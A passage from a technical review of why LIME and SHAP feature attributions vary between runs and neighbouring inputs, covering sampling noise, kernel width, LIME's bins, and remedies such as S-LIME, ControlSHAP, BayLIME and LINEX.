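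LIME's feature selection makes the variation worse. In these experiments LIME used the lasso, a regression method that adds features one at a time, choosing the one most closely correlated with what the features already chosen leave unexplained. When two features are nearly tied, a slightly different sample can reverse the choice, which can also affect later choices. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this using a formula with known local weights and two built-in near-ties. LIME's lists agreed at every position except the second and fourth, where the near-ties occurred.

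Kelodjou and colleagues used KernelSHAP to explain one prediction from the Dry Bean dataset 20 times, keeping four of the 16 features each time. With a budget of 200 feature subsets, the Jaccard index of the resulting lists was 0.74. This figure is probably an average over pairs of lists, because their formula compares all 20 lists at once and cannot give 0.74 with four features per list. The budget was about a tenth of the default, which they give as $2d+2^{11}$ for $d$ features, or 2,080 subsets for this dataset.

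In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found LIME fairly consistent on images. They explained each of 100 photographs 10 times, using the same division into patches every time, and measured agreement between the patch rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LIME averaged 0.889. Two variants that fill hidden patches with generated content scored lower, at 0.852 and 0.723. Lindl and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the content of a filled patch depends on which other patches are hidden. Their figures cover only the ten patches with the largest average weights, so they are little evidence about noise among the less important ones.

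None of these measurements can be used directly in the variance identity, which requires the variance of the scores. They record only which features an explainer selects or how it ranks them. An error too small to affect the Lipschitz ratio can swap two nearly tied features, and a large error can leave the ranking unchanged if the scores are far apart.

### Why a small kernel width makes LIME noisier

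A small kernel width is meant to keep the explanation local, but it can leave LIME with almost no usable samples. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, examined this for images. In their description, LIME hides each patch of the image with probability one half and gives a sample with $m$ hidden patches the weight

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. For an image with 20 patches and a width of 0.25, a typical sample with 10 hidden patches has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a single hidden patch reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$. Only about 2 samples in 100,000 have at most one hidden patch, so most explanations based on 1,000 samples contain none.

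When the sample weights are almost zero, errors add little to the loss in LIME's regression, so the ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient close to zero. The feature ranking then depends on tiny differences that change from run to run.

The problem fades quickly as the width grows, as measured by a standard metric called the effective sample size. With 20 patches and a width of 0.5, it takes about 510,000 weighted samples to match the precision of one unweighted sample. At a width of 1 it takes about 48, and at a width of 5 almost every sample counts fully.

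Tan and colleagues proposed building LIME's distance weights into the sampling. Their method, GLIME-Binomial, draws nearby samples more often and weights all samples equally, whereas LIME draws distant samples and then ignores them. With unlimited samples, the two methods give the same explanation, so they differ only in sampling noise. Tan and colleagues tested GLIME-Binomial on 100 photographs with 10 random seeds each. At a width of 0.25, LIME's lists of the top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400 samples.

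That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial hides each patch with a probability of only about one in 9 million at this width. All 400 samples of a 20-patch image would then almost certainly be the unaltered image, so the explanations would be consistent but contain no information about the patches. The results at larger widths are more informative. LIME improved, but GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples for similar stability.

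The paper also proves that a certain number of samples is enough for each method, and the number for LIME is exponentially larger. But these are upper bounds, so they don't prove that LIME needs that many.

This mechanism probably doesn't operate at LIME's usual settings. For tabular data, the default width is so broad that even the most distant samples keep a substantial weight. For images, the released LIME package measures distance by the angle between two lists of visible patches instead of counting hidden ones. At its default width of 0.25, a sample with half its patches hidden has a weight of about 0.5. This may be one reason why Lindl and colleagues found much better agreement than Tan and colleagues did, although the two studies also used different models and measures. (The kernel width also changes the mean explanation, which is a separate cause of instability.)

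### Reducing the noise in KernelSHAP

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. Covert and Lee proved that the variance of a modified, unbiased version of KernelSHAP falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. They could not prove this for the original, but their experiments showed the same rate. They recommend the original because its bias is negligible and its variance is much lower. On census income data, the unbiased version needed about 30 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

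They also proposed that KernelSHAP keep sampling until the largest standard deviation of any score is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because the variance falls at a predictable rate, users can forecast the number of samples needed from an early estimate. If the gap is 0.5 and the largest standard deviation is 0.02 after 1,000 samples, the 1% target is 0.005 and KernelSHAP will need about 16,000 samples in total.

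A precision of 1% is enough for reading the scores but not for measuring stability at very small distances. With 10 features and a standard deviation of 0.005 each, two independent runs differ by about 0.022. Dividing that by an input distance of 0.001 gives a ratio of 22 from sampling noise alone.

#### When KernelSHAP has no subsets left to sample

KernelSHAP's default budget covers every possible subset of features when a dataset has 11 features or fewer. Apart from the empty and full subsets, which KernelSHAP always evaluates, 11 features have 2,046 subsets, and the default budget is 2,070. With 12 features, there are 4,094 subsets and the budget is 2,072.

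According to Kelodjou and colleagues, KernelSHAP works through the subsets in layers. The first layer contains the subsets with one feature present or one absent, the second those with two present or two absent, and so on. KernelSHAP completes a layer only if the budget is large enough and the layer carries enough weight, so a sufficient budget alone does not guarantee full coverage. Otherwise, it samples at random from all the remaining layers. With the default budget and up to 11 features, every layer meets both conditions, so sampling subsets adds no noise, although a random choice of background data can still make runs differ.

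#### Paired sampling and control variates

When there are too many subsets to evaluate them all, choosing the samples better can reduce the noise. Covert and Lee's paired sampling matches each random subset of features with its complement, the features it leaves out. Each feature then appears in exactly one subset of each pair, so a chance imbalance in one tends to cancel out in the other. Across four datasets, paired sampling let KernelSHAP reach the same accuracy with about a ninth of the samples on average.

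Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, corrected the estimates with a simpler function. Their method, ControlSHAP, builds a linear or quadratic approximation of the model whose exact Shapley values it can compute from a formula. It then estimates the Shapley values of the model and the approximation from the same random subsets. The error on the approximation shows how far that particular draw was off, and ControlSHAP subtracts a matching amount from the model's scores:

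$$\tilde\phi_j=\hat\phi_j^{\text{model}}-c\,\bigl(\hat\phi_j^{\text{approx}}-\phi_j^{\text{approx}}\bigr)$$

With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.95 removes about 90% of the variance.

Goldwasser and Hooker explained 40 test inputs per dataset, 50 times each, with 1,000 subsets per run. The table shows how much variance ControlSHAP removed from KernelSHAP's leading scores when it treated the features as independent:

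| Model | Simulated data | Bank marketing | Breast cancer genes | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24% | 84% | 87% | 3% | 94% |
| Neural network | 22% | 25% | 86% | −1% | 80% |
| Random forest | 37% | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |

The gains are small for random forests because a smooth approximation fits their stepwise predictions poorly. The method is therefore least useful for the type of model that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained in their UCI experiments.

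#### Methods without random subsets

TreeSHAP is a better option for tree-based models, though it does not work for other types. It uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values exactly, so repeated runs with the same background data give the same scores.

Kelodjou and colleagues made KernelSHAP itself repeatable for any model. Their version, ST-SHAP, completes as many layers as the budget allows and samples at random only from the next one. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 subsets, ordinary KernelSHAP completes two layers and draws the other 960 subsets at random, while ST-SHAP completes three layers and draws only 50 at random. If the budget exactly covers a whole number of layers, no subsets are drawn at random and the Jaccard index is 1.

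But a repeatable explanation can still be inaccurate. The version of ST-SHAP that needs the least computation uses only the first layer. Kelodjou and colleagues compared its scores with exact SHAP values using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a match no better than giving every feature the same score. On the Boston housing data, $R^2$ averaged at least 0.98 for each of the three models. But it averaged only 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data and −0.07 for a support vector machine on Dry Bean. In those two cases, ST-SHAP replaced random error with a fixed error, which repeated runs cannot reveal.

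### Reducing the noise in LIME

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed, decides for itself how many samples to draw. Whenever the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and tests whether a fresh set of samples would be likely to put them in the same order. If the result is not significant, it increases the number of samples from $n$ to

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

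and starts again. $Z_\alpha$ is the threshold for significance and $Z_p$ is the value that the test produced. For example, a one-sided p-value of 0.2 corresponds to $Z_p=0.84$, and the 5% threshold is 1.64. S-LIME would then increase 1,000 samples to about 3,800.

An upper limit prevents endless sampling when two features are equally important. With a limit of 10,000 samples, the Jaccard index for the tumour case rose to 1 at the first four positions and to 0.85 at the fifth, where two features had almost the same effect. For the sepsis model, with a limit of 100,000, the index was 1 at most positions and 0.78 at its lowest.

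Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a stricter guarantee for both LIME and SHAP. A user chooses how many top features to report and an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and the explainer samples until it can identify those features within that error rate. Repeating an ordinary significance test until it succeeds is not valid, because each repetition adds another chance of a false positive, so one of their methods uses a sequential test designed for repeated checking. The guarantee assumes that the errors in the scores are roughly normal and independent.

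S-LIME and the ranking guarantee both stop sampling once the order of the leading features is reliable. If those features' scores are far apart, the order can be reliable while the scores are still noisy. An explainer can therefore pass either test and still have a high Lipschitz ratio at small distances.

*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) replaces most of LIME's randomness with planned samples. Its main aim is to save computation, since many of LIME's random samples lie so far from the input that they have almost no weight. It uses a technique from the design of experiments to calculate which points would determine the linear model's coefficients most precisely. With one feature, the best design has just two points, equally far from the input on either side. Evaluating the model repeatedly at the same point would add no information, so Green LIME scatters the remaining samples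 very closely around the chosen points.

Little noise remains because the scatter is so small. However, the explanation now depends on the model's behaviour near a few chosen points instead of across the whole neighbourhood. If the model is curved or jagged near those points, the mean attribution will differ from LIME's, whereas drawing more ordinary samples would leave LIME's mean unchanged.

### What a fixed seed does

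Fixing the random seed is the cheapest remedy. Repeated runs on the same input then give identical results, and two neighbouring inputs share the same random draws. Their errors are no longer independent, so the identity gains another term:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert^2=\lVert m(x)-m(x')\rVert^2+V(x)+V(x')-2C(x,x')$$

$C(x,x')$ is the covariance between the errors at the two inputs, summed over the features. If the model changes little from $x$ to $x'$, the same draws produce nearly the same errors and the last three terms almost cancel. This is why Patel's seed-matched comparison could detect changes that ordinary repeat runs would have hidden.

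A fixed seed makes the sampling error the same each time, but no smaller. A different seed will give a different attribution, and neither is necessarily closer to the mean. Someone could also try several seeds and report the most convenient result. Fixing the seed is therefore useful for testing whether an explainer responds to a change in the input, but it isn't evidence that the explainer's scores are accurate.

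### Differences that averaging cannot remove

As the number of samples grows, both variances in the identity shrink towards zero, but the squared difference between the mean attributions, $\lVert m(x)-m(x')\rVert^2$, remains because it depends only on the means.

Researchers can estimate this remainder without drawing millions of samples. One way is to measure the variance with repeat runs at each input and subtract it. Another is to run the explainer twice at each input, with independent draws, and multiply the two observed differences together:

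$$\bigl(E_1(x)-E_1(x')\bigr)\cdot\bigl(E_2(x)-E_2(x')\bigr)$$

The errors in the two differences are independent, so on average the product equals the squared difference between the means. A single estimate can still be very inaccurate when the inputs are very close, and can even be negative, so a reliable figure requires averaging over many pairs of inputs.

Some of the instability does not come from sampling. In the 2018 demonstration, the neural network had only two input features, so KernelSHAP had just two subsets to evaluate besides the empty and full ones, and subset sampling cannot explain SHAP's instability there. TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values, would not have stabilized the explanations of the UCI random forests either, because those values also jump where a forest's prediction jumps.

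## The case that LIME's bins and kernel width cause the instability

Garreau and von Luxburg derived an explicit formula for LIME's mean attribution, which is what remains after sampling noise averages out, for tabular data under the default settings. The formula depends on the input only through the bins its values fall into. The mean attribution therefore stays constant while the input's values remain in the same bins, and can jump when a single value crosses a bin edge. Garreau and von Luxburg suggested that these jumps could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018.

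### LIME's scores without sampling noise

Suppose LIME cuts each of $d$ features into $p$ bins. For a random altered copy $X$ with weight $\pi$, let $z_j$ be 1 if its $j$-th value falls in the same bin as the input's and 0 otherwise. As the number of samples grows, the score of feature $j$ converges to

$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{c^{d}}\left\{\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f(X)]-\frac{pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f(X)]\right\},\qquad c=\frac1p+\left(1-\frac1p\right)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$$

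where $\nu$ is the kernel width. The average weight of a copy is $c^d$, so dividing by it turns the expectations into weighted averages. After some algebra the formula becomes

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(X)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(X)\mid z_j=0]$$

So a feature's score is the weighted average prediction for copies in the same bin as the input on that feature, minus the weighted average for the other copies.

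The result holds for continuous features if the model's predictions are bounded, the input lies within the range of the training data and LIME uses no ridge penalty. The theorem guarantees convergence only for sample sizes far above LIME's default of 5,000, but in practice the default was enough for the average of 100 runs to match the formula for linear models with 10 and 20 features. In a test on wine data, two inputs in the same bins received explanations that differed only by sampling noise.

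The formula also limits how far a change in the model can move the scores. If retraining shifts no prediction by more than 0.01, each average moves by at most 0.01 and each score by at most 0.02. There is no such limit for small changes in the input.

### A jump with a linear model

A linear model isolates the effect of the bins because it has no curvature or steps of its own. If the model multiplies a feature by $s$, LIME's score for that feature is

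$$\beta_j=\frac{s}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}(\mu_{b^*}-\mu_b)$$

where $\mu_b$ is the average of LIME's samples in bin $b$ and $b^*$ is the input's bin. The score is $s$ times the gap between the average of the input's own bin and the average of the other bins.

If training data is spread evenly from −10 to 10, four bins have edges at −5, 0 and 5 and averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input of −0.01 is in the second bin. The other three averages have a mean of 0.83, so the score is (−2.5 − 0.83)$s$ = −3.33$s$. An input of +0.01 is in the third bin and scores +3.33$s$.

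The score changes by 6.67$s$ over a distance of 0.02, a ratio of about 333$|s|$. At ±0.001, the ratio would be 3,333$|s|$. The SHAP value is $s$ times the distance from the training average. That average is zero here, so the SHAP value changes by only 0.02$s$.

| Value of the feature | LIME score | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to −5 | −10$s$ | −10$s$ to −5$s$ |
| −5 to 0 | −3.33$s$ | −5$s$ to 0 |
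| 0 to 5 | 3.33$s$ | 0 to 5$s$ |
| 5 to 10 | 10$s$ | 5$s$ to 10$s$ |

Both scores rise by 20$s$ across the range, but SHAP rises steadily and LIME rises in three jumps. LIME is too sensitive at the bin edges and not sensitive enough between them. Inputs of −4.99 and −0.01 have the same LIME score, although their SHAP values differ by almost 5$s$. The kernel width does not appear in LIME's formula for a linear model, so changing it would not shrink the jumps.

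LIME's scores can also jump where the model's prediction doesn't change. Suppose a model has two features with four bins each, and predicts 1 in one of the sixteen boxes and 0 everywhere else. An input inside that box gets a score of 0.34 for the first feature at the documented default kernel width. An input outside the box but in the same bin on the first feature gets 0.22, because some of its altered copies land in the box. If its first value crosses into another bin, the score drops to −0.07, even though the model predicts 0 at both points and everywhere nearby.

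Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts of this kind when they explained a decision tree fitted to a single bump. They expect the artefacts to be less visible with many features, because an input is then less likely to line up with a distant bump.

### How much of the 2018 result the bins could explain

When there are many features, an input is usually close to at least one bin edge. For example, if 12 independent features each have a standard normal distribution and bin edges at the quartiles, about 94% of inputs have at least one value within 0.1 of an edge. A search that can move every feature by up to 0.1, as in the 2018 experiments, would therefore almost always find a jump. If the search could move each feature by only 0.001, about one input in 40 would be close enough to an edge, but the ratios there would be much higher. A worst-case estimate is therefore likely to reflect these jumps,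 even if most pairs of very close inputs share all their bins.

The bins can explain at most the 2018 results for LIME on the UCI datasets, and only if those experiments used binning. SHAP has no bins, and LIME does not bin images or categorical features. Garreau and von Luxburg did not rerun the experiments, so their suggestion remains a plausible conjecture.

### Changing the number of bins

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins if the exact value of the input matters. In the example above, each jump is $20s/(p-1)$. Ten bins would reduce it from 6.67$s$ to 2.22$s$ but increase the number of edges from three to nine. The ratio across any one edge would still have no upper limit.

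The number of bins can also reduce a feature's score to zero, however large $s$ is. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. An input of 1.9 falls in the middle bin, whose average is 0, and the other four averages also have a mean of 0, so the feature's score is zero. With four bins, the score for the same input is 3.33$s$. The SHAP value for this input is 1.9$s$.

In one experiment, moving from four bins to five brought the scores of all ten features of a linear model close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this a flaw, because changing the bins should not erase a meaningful feature. A score of zero is defensible for an input exactly at the average, where the SHAP value is also zero, but for an input of 1.9 it results only from where the bin edges fall.

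### What the kernel width changes

By default, LIME uses the same kernel width for every input, so the width can't make the mean explanations of two inputs in the same box differ. It does affect the mean explanation they share and, for most nonlinear models, the size of the jumps at the box's edges.

At large widths, every copy has almost the same weight and the scores settle at fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend using widths in this range and consider the default width satisfactory.

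At very small widths, the scores in their experiments fall to zero because of the ridge penalty, which shrinks the scores at narrow widths, as it does for images. The experiments included this penalty, but the formula leaves it out. They present the zeros as a consequence of the formula, which can't be right, because their own result for linear models does not depend on the width. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, found the same distortion on a one-dimensional example. They argue for dropping the penalty because LIME's samples lie exactly on the model's surface, so there is no measurement noise for it to correct.

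Between the extremes, a score can change sign. Suppose a model has two features with four bins each. When the first feature is in the input's bin, the model predicts 1 if the second is also in the input's bin and −1 if it is not. In all other cases it predicts 0. The score of the first feature is then

$$\beta_1=2w-1,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+3e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

where $w$ is the weighted share of copies whose second feature is in the input's bin. At the documented default width of 1.06, $w$ is 0.34 and the score is −0.32. At half that width, $w$ is 0.66 and the score is +0.33. The narrower kernel describes what the first feature does near this input, while the wider one mostly describes what it does elsewhere.

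Similar reversals occur with real data. In the wine data, the score of one of the four features that Garreau and von Luxburg plotted changed sign as the width grew. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit dataset (1,000 applicants, 20 features) and explained its predictions for the rest. Halving the width from the median distance between data points changed the sign of 20% of the LIME coefficients. They don't report how many signs change between two runs at the same width, so sampling noise could account for some of the reversals, especially among scores close to zero.

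#### Weights based on real distance

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that weights based on actual distance, instead of the number of mismatched bins, might reduce the artefacts from distant bumps. They had analysed such a version for linear models and normally distributed data in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020). The scores are proportional to the model's slopes, which is reassuring, but in this version the kernel width can bring a feature's score to zero even when the model is linear and uses that feature.

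In that version, the weighted samples along each feature are centred on a point that moves from the input towards the training average as the width grows. If that point reaches the middle of the input's bin, the score is zero. For a standard normal feature and an input of 0.5, the bin runs from 0 to 0.67, and the score changes sign at a width of about 0.69, whatever the slope. Using real distances therefore adds a new problem without removing the bin edges.

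#### Scores for features the model is not using

The default neighbourhood is broad enough to cover regions where the model behaves differently. Amoukou and Brunel tested this with a model of six features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model returns $X_1+X_2$ when $X_6$ is negative or zero, and $X_3+X_4$ when it is positive. For each input, they checked whether the two highest-scoring features, leaving out $X_6$, were the two the model was using. LIME was right 53% of the time and SHAP 41%. Picking two of the four features at random would give 50%.

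The formula shows why LIME does so badly. With six features and the default width, when an input has a negative $X_6$, 48% of the weight still falls on copies where $X_6$ is positive. A feature that the model ignores at this input therefore gets 93% of the score of one that it uses, if both values are in equivalent bins. The ranking depends mainly on which bins the values fall into, because outer bins receive higher scores than inner ones. Halving the width would still leave 42% of the weight on the positive side.

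### Continuous LIME

Continuous LIME, a simplified version of LIME for numerical features, removes the bins. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. It draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the input, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and fits a linear model to the raw values. It weights all samples equally because most are already close to the input.

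For a linear model with slope $s$, continuous LIME returns $s$ everywhere, so the jump of 6.67$s$ disappears. For other models, the score of feature $i$ converges to

$$m_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,f(a))}{\sigma^2}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}(a)\right],\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2I)$$

The first expression is the usual formula for a regression slope. The second follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal distributions, and is the average gradient that SmoothGrad computes. Galinkin described this equality between the two methods.

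The equality requires a model without jumps. A random forest has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad would return zeros, while continuous LIME's scores would still reflect the steps. Without bins, even a forest's mean explanation varies smoothly with the input. If a prediction rises by $h$ at a single threshold, continuous LIME's mean score changes at a rate of at most $0.24h/\sigma^2$ as the input crosses that threshold.

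#### The Lipschitz bound

If the length of the model's gradient never exceeds $G$, the mean explanation can change only at a limited rate. The paper gives the limit as $G/(2\sigma)$, but the function $f(x)=G|x|$ exceeds it. Its mean explanation is $G(2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the slope of this explanation at zero is about $0.80G/\sigma$.

The error is in a lemma about the distance between two probability distributions. The proof treats the integral of the absolute difference between their densities as the total variation distance, which is only half of that integral. With the missing factor of 2 restored, the same argument gives

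$$\lVert m(x)-m(x')\rVert_2\le\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

The mean explanation still has no jumps. The bound still does not depend on the number of features, and it weakens as the model gets steeper or the neighbourhood gets smaller.

#### Tests with 10 neighbours per input

Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks on simulated data, financial records of Polish companies and records of online shopping sessions. For each test input, they drew 10 neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature. They explained the input and its neighbours with $\sigma=1$, recorded the largest change in the attribution and averaged it over the test set.

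The average fell towards zero as the number of samples per explanation increased. Extra samples reduce only sampling noise, so this noise caused most of the change at small sample sizes. The small remainder is consistent with a smooth mean explanation. SmoothGrad levelled off sooner, after about 200 samples, and at a lower value. Since the two methods have the same mean, SmoothGrad's advantage must come from lower noise. Ten random neighbours are a milder test than the 2018 searches for the worst point, and the study did not run default LIME for comparison.

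On the company data, a smaller $\sigma$ gave stable explanations with fewer samples, even though the bound becomes ten times weaker when $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1. The bound and this result are compatible because the bound limits the change in the mean explanation, whereas the experiment also measured noise. A smooth network is almost linear within a small neighbourhood, so a linear model fits the samples closely and the fitted slopes vary little between runs. For a smoothly curved function, the noise in a slope is roughly proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples.

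The bound is also too loose for smooth models, because it allows for sharp kinks like the one in $|x|$, where an explanation based on a small neighbourhood changes quickly from one slope to the other. The networks in these tests used a smooth activation function, so their gradients change gradually, and the average gradient can't change faster than the gradient itself. A random forest would probably show the opposite pattern near a threshold, with more noise as $\sigma$ shrinks, because a step is still a jump however small the neighbourhood.

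The paper's separate estimate of the number of samples required also rises as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this increase results from their worst-case analysis.

### What the remedies give up

#### Switching off the bins

Without bins, LIME's scores are slopes. They describe how changing a feature's value affects the prediction, but no longer show whether being in the range containing the current value raised it.

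Users can switch off the bins in the LIME package, but the result differs from continuous LIME. The version that Visani and colleagues describe draws samples from a normal distribution fitted to the training data, then gives more weight to those near the input. With 12 standardised features and the documented default kernel width of 2.6, the centre of the weighted samples is only 13% of the way from the training average to the input. The explanations have no jumps, but they are stable partly because every input has nearly the same neighbourhood. Sampling around the input, or using a much narrower kernel, would make them more local.

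#### Choosing a width for each input

Wider kernels generally give more consistent results but a worse fit. Visani and colleagues' method, OptiLIME, lets the user choose how well the linear model must fit, for example an $R^2$ of 0.9, and then searches for the largest kernel width that achieves it. Because $R^2$ varies from run to run, OptiLIME searches with Bayesian optimisation, using 60 trial widths in the one-dimensional example.

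The case study used a model of the risk of death, trained on health records with 79 features. With a target of 0.9, the method chose different kernel widths for two people. One extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of the 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of the 49-year-old.

OptiLIME improves agreement between repeated runs on the same input. Visani and colleagues did not test its effect on neighbouring inputs, which is uncertain. It could make their explanations less stable, because two similar people may now receive different kernel widths, and a change of width can reverse a score.

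OptiLIME also found that explanations were less stable with narrow kernels, whereas continuous LIME converged faster with a small $\sigma$. The two results are compatible because only OptiLIME samples the whole range of the data, so a narrow kernel gives most of its samples very little weight.

#### Adding prior knowledge

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, combine LIME's estimate with a prior estimate of each score. In the simplest case, with one standardised feature and $n$ equally weighted samples, the result is

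$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is LIME's estimate and $w$ is the weight of each sample. The parameters $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set how much confidence to place in the prior and in the new samples. With $w=1$, $\lambda/\alpha=200$ and 100 samples, the prior supplies two-thirds of the score. With 1,000 samples it supplies one-sixth.

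BayLIME's prior does not depend on the kernel width, so it reduces the effect of changing the width. Zhao and colleagues compared explanations for 5,000 random pairs of widths, with a sample large enough to keep noise low. BayLIME was clearly less sensitive to the width than LIME when it had an informative prior, and about as sensitive when it did not.

A prior can shrink the jumps at bin edges but not remove them. If two neighbouring inputs shared a prior that supplied two-thirds of the score, the jump of 6.67$s$ would fall to 2.2$s$, but the ratio of the jump to the distance between the inputs would still grow without limit as that distance shrank.

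BayLIME's explanations also depend on a prior, not only on the model's behaviour near the input. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", though they argue that every Bayesian method carries this risk. In one test, they explained image classifiers that had a backdoor, a hidden pattern that forces a wrong answer. For one classifier, the prior came from a detection tool that had missed the pattern completely, but BayLIME's explanations still overlapped with the true pattern slightly more than LIME's did (0.406 against 0.385, on a scale from 0 to 1).

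#### Keeping only the scores that agree

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) presents LINEX, a method that gives up information about features whose effect is uncertain. LINEX resamples LIME's neighbourhood to create two versions and fits a linear model to each. A feature's score is the slope with the smaller absolute value, or zero if the two slopes have opposite signs. Slopes of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.3, while slopes of 0.5 and −0.2 give 0.

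This rule results from a game between the two models, whose coefficients are added to give the explanation. Each model in turn adjusts its own coefficients, within a fixed limit, to bring the sum closer to the slope that suits it best. When those slopes have opposite signs, the two models' coefficients move in opposite directions until both reach the limit and cancel out.

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared the attributions of test examples with those of their closest neighbours in the test data. On the iris dataset of flower measurements, the average difference was 0.319 with LIME and 0.044 with LINEX. Smaller attributions alone would reduce this difference, but the consistency of their signs also rose from 0.646 to 0.802, where 1 means that the signs never change. The two methods' linear models fitted the predictions about equally well.

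The increase in error was larger on a dataset of clothing images, where both LINEX and its competitor, a variant of LIME, used realistic neighbours. Compared with the LIME variant, LINEX reduced the difference between neighbouring explanations from 0.007 to 0.002 but raised the local model's average error from 0.001 to 0.100.

LINEX is most likely to give a feature a score of zero where the feature's influence reverses, as can happen near the boundary between two classes. Dhurandhar and colleagues see this as an advantage for people who want to change a decision. It would make little sense to advise one loan applicant to raise their salary and a very similar one to lower it. But someone looking for faults in the model may want to know about such a reversal, and a score of zero hides it.

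Resampling can also miss a jump caused by the bins. Both versions come from the same neighbourhood, so with enough samples their slopes converge to the same value and LINEX has no difference to correct. If LINEX used LIME's default bins, both slopes would be −3.33$s$ on one side of the edge and +3.33$s$ on the other, so LINEX would not remove the jump.

#### Replacing the bins with regions

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, explains regions of inputs instead of individual inputs. It retrains a model without each feature in turn, records how much the prediction error grows for each example, and groups examples with similar results into regions. Every input in a region receives the same scores, which are the region's average increase in error for each feature. The scores show how much a feature matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

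On the six-feature model, R-LOCO identified the locally used features 97% of the time. This model consists of separate regions with simple rules, which suits the method. On a more complicated model with interactions between features, R-LOCO identified them 67% of the time, compared with 44% for both LIME and SHAP.

R-LOCO's scores can jump at the border of a region, just as LIME's can at the edge of a bin, but R-LOCO's borders depend on the model's behaviour rather than on the quartiles of the data. For the six-feature model, a decision tree trained to reproduce the regions split first at $X_6=0$, where the model switches from one rule to the other. Amoukou and Brunel present R-LOCO as a way to avoid unstable local explanations, but their experiments do not measure how much its scores change between neighbouring inputs.

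## How SHAP's replacement of removed features affects stability

Unlike LIME, SHAP has no kernel width to tune, so its neighbourhood depends on the values that replace removed features. Each query keeps some values from the input and takes the rest from elsewhere. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions because each way of choosing the replacement values gives different scores.

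### Three ways to replace a removed feature

Suppose a model uses age and years of work experience, and SHAP removes experience for a 22-year-old. It could fill the gap in three ways:

- Baseline replacement uses one fixed value for everyone, such as the average of 15 years.
- Marginal replacement averages over values from the whole population, whatever the person's age. Some queries will describe a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience.
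- Conditional replacement averages only over values that are plausible given the features SHAP has kept, such as zero to four years.

KernelSHAP normally uses marginal replacement. It copies all the replacement values from the same background row, so they are consistent with each other but not necessarily with the values it keeps. Conditional replacement requires estimating how the features depend on each other, and Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) write in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* that this problem has no ideal solution.

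### What each choice guarantees

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out how fast the prediction $v_x(S)$, with only the features in $S$ kept, can change as the input $x$ changes. (How this carries over to the scores themselves depends on the model, the subject of the next section.)

With baseline or marginal replacement, two neighbouring inputs receive the same replacement values. Their hybrids differ only in the features that SHAP keeps. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

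$$|v_x(S)-v_{x'}(S)|\le L\,\lVert x_S-x'_S\rVert_2$$

so removing features never makes the prediction more sensitive than the model itself.

With conditional replacement, the replacement values change too. If the person's age rises from 22 to 23, the plausible range of experience also shifts. This adds a second term:

$$|v_x(S)-v_{x'}(S)|\le L\,\lVert x_S-x'_S\rVert_2+2B\,d_{TV}$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute value the model can output, and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If $d_{TV}$ grows by at most $M$ per unit of distance between the inputs, the constant becomes $L+2BM$. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero and conditional replacement is the same as marginal replacement.

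For standardised, normally distributed features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues give

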